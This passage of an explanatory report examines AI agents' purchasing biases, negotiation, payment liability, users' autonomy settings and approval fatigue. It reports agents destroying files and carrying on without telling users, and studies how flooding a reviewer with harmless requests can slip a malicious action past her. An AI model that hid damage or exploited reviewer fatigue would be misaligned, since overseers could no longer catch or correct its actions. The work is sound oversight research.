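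Labels also influenced the agents. An "Overall Pick" badge raised the chance that an agent chose a product from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" tag lowered it to 8% or 9%. Sellers could also influence the agents by having another AI rewrite one product's description. The rewrites invented no features but raised that product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points. Three-quarters of them had no significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

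None of this measures how much worse off a user would be, because the shopper had stated no preferences, so there was no right answer. Human shoppers also favour the top of a page and respond to badges, and the experiment had no human group for comparison. An agent's biases may also change when its model is updated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. Ruth would do better to give her assistant conditions it can check, such as a colour or a maximum price, and to be wary of asking it for "a good one".

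### When agents negotiate with each other

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents bargain over real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also had a budget, and the seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost. They could exchange offers for up to 30 rounds. The nine models ranged from GPT-3.5 to o3, and the newest dates from early 2025.

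To estimate what a weak model costs its user, the researchers compared 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. DeepSeek-R1 was the strong model.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average price | Difference from two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | $1,423,090 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | $1,438,834 | +1.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | $1,452,699 | +2.1% |
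| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | $1,325,570 | −6.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | $1,221,980 | −14.1% |

A buyer with GPT-3.5 paid about $30,000 more than a buyer with DeepSeek-R1, while a seller with GPT-3.5 received about $201,000 less. The seller's profit would fall by a larger percentage than the revenue, because costs stayed the same. The averages are above a million dollars, so they must come mostly from the houses, and these percentage differences may not apply to a phone. If they did, a buyer with a weak agent would pay about $8 more on a $400 purchase, so the choice of model matters much more to someone selling a house.

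Some agents also exceeded their budgets. GPT-3.5 did so in 6.25% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 11.76%, compared with 2.73% for o3. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price. The budget in this experiment was only an instruction to the agent. A properly checked payment mandate with a maximum amount would have stopped the payment, but not the agent's promise to buy.

Agents with larger budgets got smaller discounts, and some of the weaker ones paid more than the retail price, often after revealing their budget when the seller's agent asked for it. Part of the difference in discounts is automatic, since an agent that keeps to a budget below retail can only buy at a discount, but that doesn't explain why some paid more than retail. If Ruth would pay up to $2,000 for a used car but hopes to pay $1,700, she would do better to give her agent a budget of $1,700 and approve anything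 higher herself.

### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

A mandate can provide evidence of what Ruth approved if there is a dispute, but it doesn't determine who bears the loss. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* leaves open whether the user, the agent's developer, the merchant or a payment company is accountable for an incorrect purchase. Disputes are resolved under existing law and the card networks' rules.

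Nearly every U.S. state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a binding contract that no person has reviewed. So if Ruth's assistant buys a ticket for the wrong day, Ruth will usually owe the fare. The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but a use counts as unauthorized only if the person making it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. If Ruth gave the assistant her card, its purchases will rarely count as unauthorized.

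Debit cards carry more risk. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Ruth's liability can rise from $50 to $500 if she takes more than two business days to report a lost or stolen card, and further if she ignores her statement for 60 days. The Act also generally doesn't cover transfers by someone she gave the card to, until she tells the bank to stop them. Congress wrote these rules for people, so applying them to software is partly a matter of interpretation.

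Liability under the EU's second Payment Services Directive also depends on consent. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer usually bears at most €50 unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A payment within limits that Ruth signed would probably count as authorised, even if she disliked the flight. The directive also requires customers to authenticate most online payments for a specific amount and payee. Approving a final basket with her fingerprint fits that requirement well, but approving "up to $400 at either airline" may need an exemption or a second confirmation.

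| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief used Ruth's card details | Mostly the bank or the merchant |
| The airline issued a different ticket from the one it signed for | The airline |
| The assistant bought the wrong day, within her limits | Ruth, unless she can get a refund |
| A payment exceeded her signed limit | Open to dispute, but the records may show who failed to check it |

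The terms of service may restrict any claim Ruth has against the company that sold her the assistant. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, but they cover only injury, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't reimburse her for an unwanted ticket.

### What refunds and spending caps change

EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, but this right doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms booked for particular dates. US federal law gives no general right to return things bought online, but it requires airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or to refund a ticket cancelled within 24 hours, if the customer books at least a week before the flight. The rule doesn't cover travel agencies, so Ruth has a reason to limit her assistant to buying directly from airlines.

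The right to a refund can make delegating a purchase worthwhile. Suppose the assistant saves Ruth half an hour per booking, which she values at $15, but books the wrong $400 flight 5% of the time. Without refunds, its mistakes cost her an average of $20 per booking, so she is better off booking flights herself. If she can cancel free of charge and catches 80% of the mistakes in time, the average cost falls to $4, and delegating is worth the risk.

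A spending cap limits the size of a mistake but doesn't make one less likely. If the cap applies only to each payment, the assistant can still overspend by making several, so Ruth also needs a limit on the total. If she sets the cap too low, the assistant will miss flights she would have been glad to buy. The cap is most useful against rare errors that would cost more than she can afford. Naming the acceptable flights and checking the confirmation the same day protects her better against a booking for the wrong date.

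## How much autonomy users grant in practice

Researchers use different methods to measure how much autonomy an agent could handle, how much its settings permit, and how much it uses. Ruth's assistant, for example, has a spending cap of $400, but it might be trustworthy with $4,000, and it might never spend more than $50.

| Autonomy | Usual measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent could handle | Success on test tasks, graded by how long they take a person | Test tasks are tidier than real work, and failing them harms nobody |
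| What its settings permit | Share of users or sessions with auto-approve or similar permissions | The agent may never use the permission |
| What it exercises | Running time, actions per instruction, interruptions by the user | Running time includes waiting and depends on the agent's speed |

### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

Most figures on how much autonomy agents exercise come from the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic's February 2026 study drew on millions of interactions. The company could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but it could see only separate tool calls on its public API, which other firms use to build on its models. It sampled 998,481 of those calls. Privacy rules kept its researchers from reading the records, so Claude classified them.

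Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the longest turns grew longer. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks. Someone who takes 20 turns a day would have a turn above the 99.9th percentile once every 50 days on average.

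Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

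The switch to auto-approve probably can't explain the whole increase in interruptions. If it did, and both kinds of session had the same number of turns, users would have to interrupt about 21% of auto-approved turns and only 1% of the others. A difference that large is possible, but it seems more likely that experienced users also interrupt more within each mode, perhaps because they attempt harder tasks. The Decoder instead concluded from Anthropic's figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, since the rate nearly doubled but users still left 91% of turns alone.

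Many interruptions are also unrelated to catching mistakes. In 17% of them, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent in 32% of interruptions. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

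Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On complex tasks, it did this more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval before an action in 11%.

On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. These figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes misclassified calls as involving a person. It's a little worrying that people were least involved in the most complex tasks, though it's hard to approve every step when a task has hundreds.

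Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared irreversible, but this figure can understate how many tasks include an irreversible action. If an agent reads 124 files and then emails a customer, one of its 125 calls, or 0.8%, is irreversible. The overall figure could therefore be 0.8% even if every task ended in an irreversible action.

### What users' settings allow

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had written a rule that let the agent run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

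Nearly everyone who wrote one of these rules permitted almost anything. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that runs code in a programming language such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python program can delete a folder or upload it to a stranger's server.

The same post reports that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. The 40% in the February study covered only the most experienced users, so the lower figure doesn't show a decline. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, but this figure is harder to interpret because a single click was enough to count.

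Anthropic published these numbers to justify changing the default on most of its plans to automated review, in which a model checks the agent's actions. It therefore had an interest in showing that users had already abandoned manual approval. But a count of settings depends less on judgment than Claude's estimates of risk or human involvement do. Settings recorded after the change in August will be weaker evidence of what users want, because many people will have kept the new default.

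### Longer runs and several agents at once

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* is based on Claude Code records from Jellyfish's customers in spring 2026. The 99.9th percentile duration was 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's figure. The median was one minute, the shortest duration the method can record.

An agent can run for a long time without doing much work. Jellyfish looked closely at a few long runs and found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated checks on its code to finish. Another checked something every ten minutes and produced nothing. If Ruth's assistant spends an hour on hold with an airline, it has run for an hour but made hardly any decisions.

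Jellyfish also reports that 83% of the longest turns had low supervision, meaning the user was active for at most 30% of the time, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile of length. Turn length alone explains some of that gap, because two minutes of activity is half of a four-minute turn but about 2% of a 94-minute one.

Running time also doesn't show how many agents a person uses at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of users of OpenAI's Codex ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. Three agents working side by side for ten minutes do half an hour of work, and their user has a third as much attention for each.

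People have also begun to delegate bigger tasks. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenAI, found that the share of individual users who had requested a task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) puts that share at 25.6%, compared with 80.6% for tasks of more than half an hour. A model estimated how long the tasks would take. Users were counted after a single request of that length, so the figures show how many have tried this at least once.

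Exercised autonomy can also be measured by counting how many decisions the user and the agent each make. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average. If Ruth used her assistant this way, she would choose the city, dates and budget, and it would choose the websites, the search terms and the order in which to compare fares.

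### Trust or convenience?

The rise in auto-approve that Anthropic attributes to growing trust could appear even if nobody's trust changed at all.

Suppose 100 people start using an agent, and 20 of them turn on auto-approve on the first day while 80 never do. People who dislike answering prompts are probably more likely to quit if they don't discover the setting. If all 20 auto-approvers stay but only 30 of the others do, the share of users with auto-approve on rises from 20% to 40%, even though no one changed the setting after the first day. People would leave gradually, so the share would rise smoothly.

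The most experienced users in the February study were unusual. Anthropic's auto-approve data covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so reaching 750 sessions took about five a day, including weekends. People who work at that pace may have had more tolerance for risk from the start, or more to gain from skipping approval prompts.

There is also good evidence that people relax their permissions for convenience. They wrote broad permission rules. If they relaxed permissions only where the agent had earned trust, they would mostly write narrow ones, such as a rule that lets it run a particular test. They also approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they find the prompts tedious but still care about the direction of the work.

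Convenience is less likely to explain the interruptions, since someone who only wanted to be left alone would not keep stopping the agent. The interruptions are fairly good evidence that some experienced users continue to watch what the agent does. But Anthropic acknowledges that heavy users may take on harder work, which needs more correction no matter how much they trust the agent.

Knowledge of the task may matter as much as trust or convenience. In the study of 400,000 sessions, the agent took about five actions per instruction from users whom the classifier rated as novices at the task, and about twelve per instruction from experts. The difference remained when Anthropic compared similar kinds of work, occupations and months. An accountant who has never written a program can count as an expert if she tells the agent exactly which rules a reconciliation must follow. She may trust the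 agent no more than a novice does, but her instruction gives it enough to work on for longer.

Following the same people over time would show whether users changed their minds or whether the mix of users changed as some left. The new default in August also allows a test, because it moved many people off manual approval who hadn't asked for the change. If they began to interrupt more often, that would suggest that most people supervise by interrupting once the approval prompts disappear. If they didn't, the earlier figures probably came from unusually watchful users who had chosen auto-approve themselves.

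### Could agents handle more than they are given?

In February, Anthropic claimed that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. The Decoder points out that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, have argued much the same. All three companies sell agents, so they have a commercial interest in the claim.

The evidence most people remember compares Claude Code use with tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. METR's newer figures make the contrast look far greater. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, on harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public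 models can complete work that takes a person up to 27 hours, and that this figure is doubling about every 3.6 months.

METR's time horizons measure task difficulty. A time horizon of 27 hours means that a model completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, though the model might need only one hour. If Ruth's assistant files 2,000 receipts in six minutes, it has done a day or two of her work in one short turn. Anthropic warned that time horizons and turn lengths aren't directly comparable, and the gap between them is almost no evidence of unused autonomy.

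It is easy to confuse how long a task would take a person with how long an agent spent on it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that over half of its researchers' successful "4-8 hour tasks" had needed at least one human intervention. Fortune described those hours as the time the agents took, but they were an estimate of how long a person would take.

A fairer comparison measures task length in human hours for both. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents inside OpenAI completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 13% in March. For two-to-four-hour tasks, the rate rose from 23% to 46%. If everyday research resembled METR's tests, a model with a 27-hour horizon should finish well over half of the tasks in both groups. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have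 changed which tasks they assigned. They may also have stepped in when the agent would have finished alone, so 35% could understate what it can do.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated METR-style time horizons from models' benchmark scores and compared them with how the same models did on work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Converting benchmark scores into hours adds uncertainty, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

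METR's tasks favour the agent more than most office work does. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as self-contained and well specified, and its human times are for skilled people with little prior context, such as new hires. An employee who knows the project could be much faster. Models did worse where success depended on judgment. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

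The horizon estimates are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. However, a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applied to the 27-hour figure, the true value could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

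Even if the horizon were exact, Ruth couldn't use it alone to decide how much to delegate, because it is set at a 50% success rate. Suppose a report would take her 27 hours, the assistant has an even chance of getting it right, and she needs three hours to check the result. She saves 27 hours half the time, so delegating saves her time on average if a failed attempt takes less than 21 hours to clean up. She can throw away a bad draft in less time than that, but the cleanup may take longer if the draft has already gone to a client.

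Anthropic also had evidence that avoids the confusion over hours. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that something besides capability was limiting them. In Jellyfish's records, turns jumped to over 150 minutes after Claude Opus 4.7 came out but soon settled near 90 minutes, within the previous model's range. This fits Anthropic's account fairly well, although waiting time makes both sets of data less clear.

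At Anthropic, the success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People intervened less without getting worse results, but better models could have produced both changes. A more convincing test would let the agents of randomly chosen users run longer between check-ins, then compare the finished work and any damage with those of other users. On present evidence, agents could probably handle somewhat more autonomy than users grant them in well-specified work that is easy to check, such as code with good tests, but there is much less reason to expect this elsewhere.

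### Whether people can still step in

People who supervise agents by interrupting them need to be able to tell when to interrupt. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents erodes this ability. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" (1983), the idea that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails.

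One argument is that a running agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them, so users rely on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, assume that the agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. A related argument is that, over months, users do less of the underlying work and their own skill fades. A user who has stopped writing code may still press "stop" when the agent hangs but no longer notice that it has chosen a bad design.

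This is a position paper, and much of its evidence on lost skill comes from essay writing, chatbots and older automation. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt agents more than new users do, which suggests that oversight doesn't simply fade with use. But the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many errors people miss, and in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, paid testers caught fewer of the dangerous ones as sessions went on. Nobody seems to have tracked whether the same users get better or worse at spotting an agent's errors over several months.

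Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses at important points and to help users catch up on what the agent is doing. They want employers to rotate overseers and keep their skills in use. These measures would take up some of the time that agents save. An employer could reasonably accept the lost time for a payment system but not for a folder of meeting notes.

In October 2026, The Next Web reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella believes that companies should treat advanced models like powerful insiders who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, requires them to accept being shut down.

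A reliable stop control would have helped Summer Yue, who was watching her agent and knew at once that something was wrong. It is less useful to someone with four agents running in other windows, and it would not have helped the company whose database an agent deleted in nine seconds.

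## Approval fatigue

Instead of relying on a stop button, Ruth could have her assistant ask permission before every action. If it asks 100 times a day and nearly all the requests are harmless, she will probably read the first few and click "allow" on the rest. Approval fatigue is this tendency to check requests less carefully when there are many and most are harmless. A prompt protects Ruth from a bad action only if she notices that she should refuse it.

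### Why people stop reading

One cause is habituation, in which a person's response to a signal weakens because it keeps appearing without consequence. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after a run of similar requests. In the survey, 33.6% of practitioners said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. Just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, though people may well overstate this.

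Reading requests also takes time. At 30 seconds each, 100 requests would take Ruth 50 minutes, and the agent does nothing while it waits. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

Skimming approval requests can be sensible. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous and approving it would cost Ruth $500. The expected loss per request is then five cents, while spending 30 seconds reading it takes 25 cents' worth of her time if she values an hour at $30. If the dangerous request would cost her $50,000, the expected loss is $5 per request and she should read every one. But she often can't tell which of these situations she is in until something goes wrong.

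Prompts also often hide what an action will do. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of a user who asks OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex responds with a dense shell script and offers to stop asking about the command that edits the file. A user who accepts the offer also approves later edits made with that command.

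A short command can hide even more. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in setup.py. Even if Ruth were rested and attentive, she couldn't tell from the request what that code does. Uninformative prompts probably also make fatigue worse, because people who learn nothing from reading them have little reason to keep doing it.

### Browser warnings and consent dialogs

Researchers studied these problems long before AI agents existed. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool different versions of a consent dialog. The more a version looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it, presumably because they had clicked through so many licences before. This suggests that habituation can carry over to a new prompt that looks familiar.

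Results for browser warnings are more encouraging. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People continued past only 9% to 23% of warnings about malware and phishing. When the browser couldn't verify a site's identity, they continued past 33.0% of warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

Malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, whereas a harmless configuration mistake could easily set off an identity warning. People therefore mostly heeded the warnings that were worth heeding. This difference in accuracy doesn't explain the gap between Firefox and Chrome in how often people continued past identity warnings, but part of that gap may come from how Akhawe and Felt counted. Firefox remembered a site that the user had accepted, while Chrome warned about it on every visit. Someone who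 left one suspicious site and visited a second one nine times would have continued past 50% of the warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

People also showed signs of fatigue. In Chrome, the most common identity error made up 56% of these warnings, and people continued past it 81.8% of the time. Expired certificates made up 17.6%, and people continued past them 57.4% of the time. People also clicked through the most common error faster, which Akhawe and Felt attribute to warning fatigue. But an expired certificate may also get more attention because it appears on a site that used to work.

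Most permission prompts from agents are more like the identity warnings than the malware warnings, since they appear often and usually concern something harmless. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) warns that because commercial agents rely on such prompts, users are more likely to ignore warnings or grant too much access.

### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%. Neither figure alone shows that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 3% deserved refusal.

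Let *b* be the share of requests that deserve refusal, *c* the share of those that the reviewer refuses, and *f* the share of good requests that she refuses by mistake. Then

approval rate = 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*.

If 3% of requests deserve refusal (*b* = 3%), a reviewer who refuses exactly those requests and one who refuses 3% of all requests at random both approve 97%. The first catches every bad request, while the second catches 3% of them on average. The approval rate is therefore informative only to someone who knows *b*. If *b* were 10%, a reviewer who approved 97% could have caught at most three in ten bad requests.

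The approval rate also depends on which requests reach the user. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code showed 84% fewer prompts when commands could run in a sandbox without approval. If a sandbox removed 84 harmless requests out of 100 and three of the remaining 16 were bad, a reviewer who made no mistakes would approve 81% of requests instead of 97%. So the rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users grew more tired, that Claude made fewer bad requests, or that the two figures covered different users and prompts.

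Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the 39% of plans that users reject. The contrast shows that users don't click "yes" to whatever appears. It is weaker evidence that they read plans more carefully than commands. A plan contains many choices, and rejecting it may be the easiest way to change one of them, while a command to run a test gives users much less to disagree with.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) over seven months in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

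Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, because people who had only learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. However, comment counts are a poor measure of inspection. Reviewers mostly comment when they want something changed, so if the agents' code improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if everyone read every line. Yu and colleagues did find that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which is some evidence that better code isn't the whole explanation. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate, and the researchers had no direct measure of the code's quality.

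Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people spend less time on each review while their approval rate stays the same. This pattern would be a useful warning sign, although people also get faster as they get better at a task. Deliberately giving reviewers a bad request is the surest way to find out whether they would catch one.

### The planted-command experiment

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether people would approve dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the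 same commands to its automated review.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and automated review blocked 937 (89%). Readers can calculate the full comparison from Anthropic's figures for where the two disagreed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated review blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated review allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. They caught six of the 116 commands that automated review missed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. A company that assumed human and automated review fail independently would overestimate how much a human reviewer adds.

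Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session explains few of the misses. Testers missed about 86% of the commands overall, and would still have missed about 83% if they had kept up their early performance. They may have brought old habits, failed to understand the commands, or not cared what happened to a test environment.

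Some of the decline may not be fatigue either. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the dangerous prompt's position. Even if it did, only testers who got through more than 50 prompts could see a dangerous one after that point, and they may have clicked fastest from the start. For example, careful testers might always catch 20% of dangerous commands and hasty ones 5%. If four-fifths of the people who see the command early are careful and everyone who sees it late is hasty, the catch rate falls from 17% to 5% without anyone becoming less attentive. To rule this out, Anthropic could compare catch rates for early and late commands only among testers who completed equally long sessions at a similar pace.

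People would probably do better on their own computers. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and older laboratory studies of browser warnings had the same weakness. Akhawe and Felt describe one study in which more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through. In another, 53% of all participants continued past a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% did among those who used their own passwords.

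Anthropic also sells the automated review that did better in the comparison. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often either reviewer would have stopped a harmless one. In its earlier post, the company conceded that automated review was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The experiment is strong evidence that paid testers rarely take such care, but the gap of 75 percentage points shouldn't be applied to people protecting their own work.

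### When agents damage files

To study harm outside the laboratory, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Most came from GitHub, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a government database of software flaws. In 158 reports, someone had suffered harm. The others described a demonstrated attack or a flaw not yet shown to cause harm.

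Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

The researchers counted problems with user review as a cause in 105 of the 290 reports. The user had auto-approved the agent's actions in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with six reports involving both. Other causes were more common, with mistakes by the model contributing to 168 reports and weaknesses in the harness to 218.

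Zhong and colleagues plausibly explain auto-approval as an escape from hundreds of prompts per session, but users can also enable it on their first day, before prompts have tired them. The 80 reports involving auto-approval, 28% of the total, don't show that it makes damage more likely. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed. If other agents' users behaved similarly, auto-approval would appear in about a quarter of the reports even if it made no difference. The reports also leave out every case in which someone read a prompt and refused, because people have no reason to post about damage that didn't happen.

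The 31 uninformative prompts leave open how much better people would do if they could see an action's effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

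Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt and judged 12 requests, six of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
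| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People who saw only a short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests, although 12 requests were probably too few to cause fatigue. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, with an estimated reduction of 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It didn't help with violations that depended on several steps in sequence, where people approved 7 of 30 requests with either prompt.

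Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than anyone should meet in ordinary work, and people look harder when they keep finding problems. The better prompts also took about twice as long to judge as the short description. At the median times, judging 100 requests would take roughly 55 minutes with the consequence stated and 27 minutes without it. Better prompts could therefore make fatigue worse unless the agent also asks less often.

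### Attention as a budget

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats a reviewer's attention as a budget that every request uses up. In the model, a reviewer catches every dangerous action until she has answered *C* requests, which is her capacity. After that, each further request makes her two percentage points less reliable, until she catches only 20%. After *n* requests, her reliability is

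*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

Suppose Ruth's capacity is 25. If her assistant sends her 25 requests and five are dangerous, she catches all five. If it adds 100 harmless requests, and the dangerous ones are now the 25th, 50th, 75th, 100th and 125th, her chances of catching them are 100%, 50%, 20%, 20% and 20%. On average she catches only 2.1 of the five, because the harmless requests used up attention she needed for the dangerous ones.

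Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which he had labelled as needing approval or blocking. Software rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. Actions that scored below a threshold went ahead, and the rest went to the simulated reviewer. A low threshold sends the reviewer too many requests, but raising it lets more of the dangerous actions through without review.

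| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when she reviewed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, reviewing everything was worse than reviewing about two-thirds of the actions. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 and the policy sent her 88% of routine actions, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When the policy sent her 26% of routine actions, the chance stayed at zero until the attacker had added about 100 harmless ones.

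These are simulations, and Turan says their main result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire; he didn't measure the curve on people. Real reviewers also miss things when they are fresh, as the testers did, and they can recover after a break, which the formula ignores. It is also hard to agree on what reviewers should catch. When a language model labelled the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers, the "pragmatic" one considered 87 safe and the "cautious" one only 45.

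Fatigue alone doesn't make extra approval requests harmful. If the added requests are as likely to be dangerous as the original ones, a tired reviewer still catches some of them, so the total she catches goes up. Asking less often is safer only if the system can pick out the requests that are less likely to be dangerous and skip those. An agent that stopped asking about a random third of its actions would save the reviewer some work but make her less safe.

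### Is approval almost the same as full autonomy?

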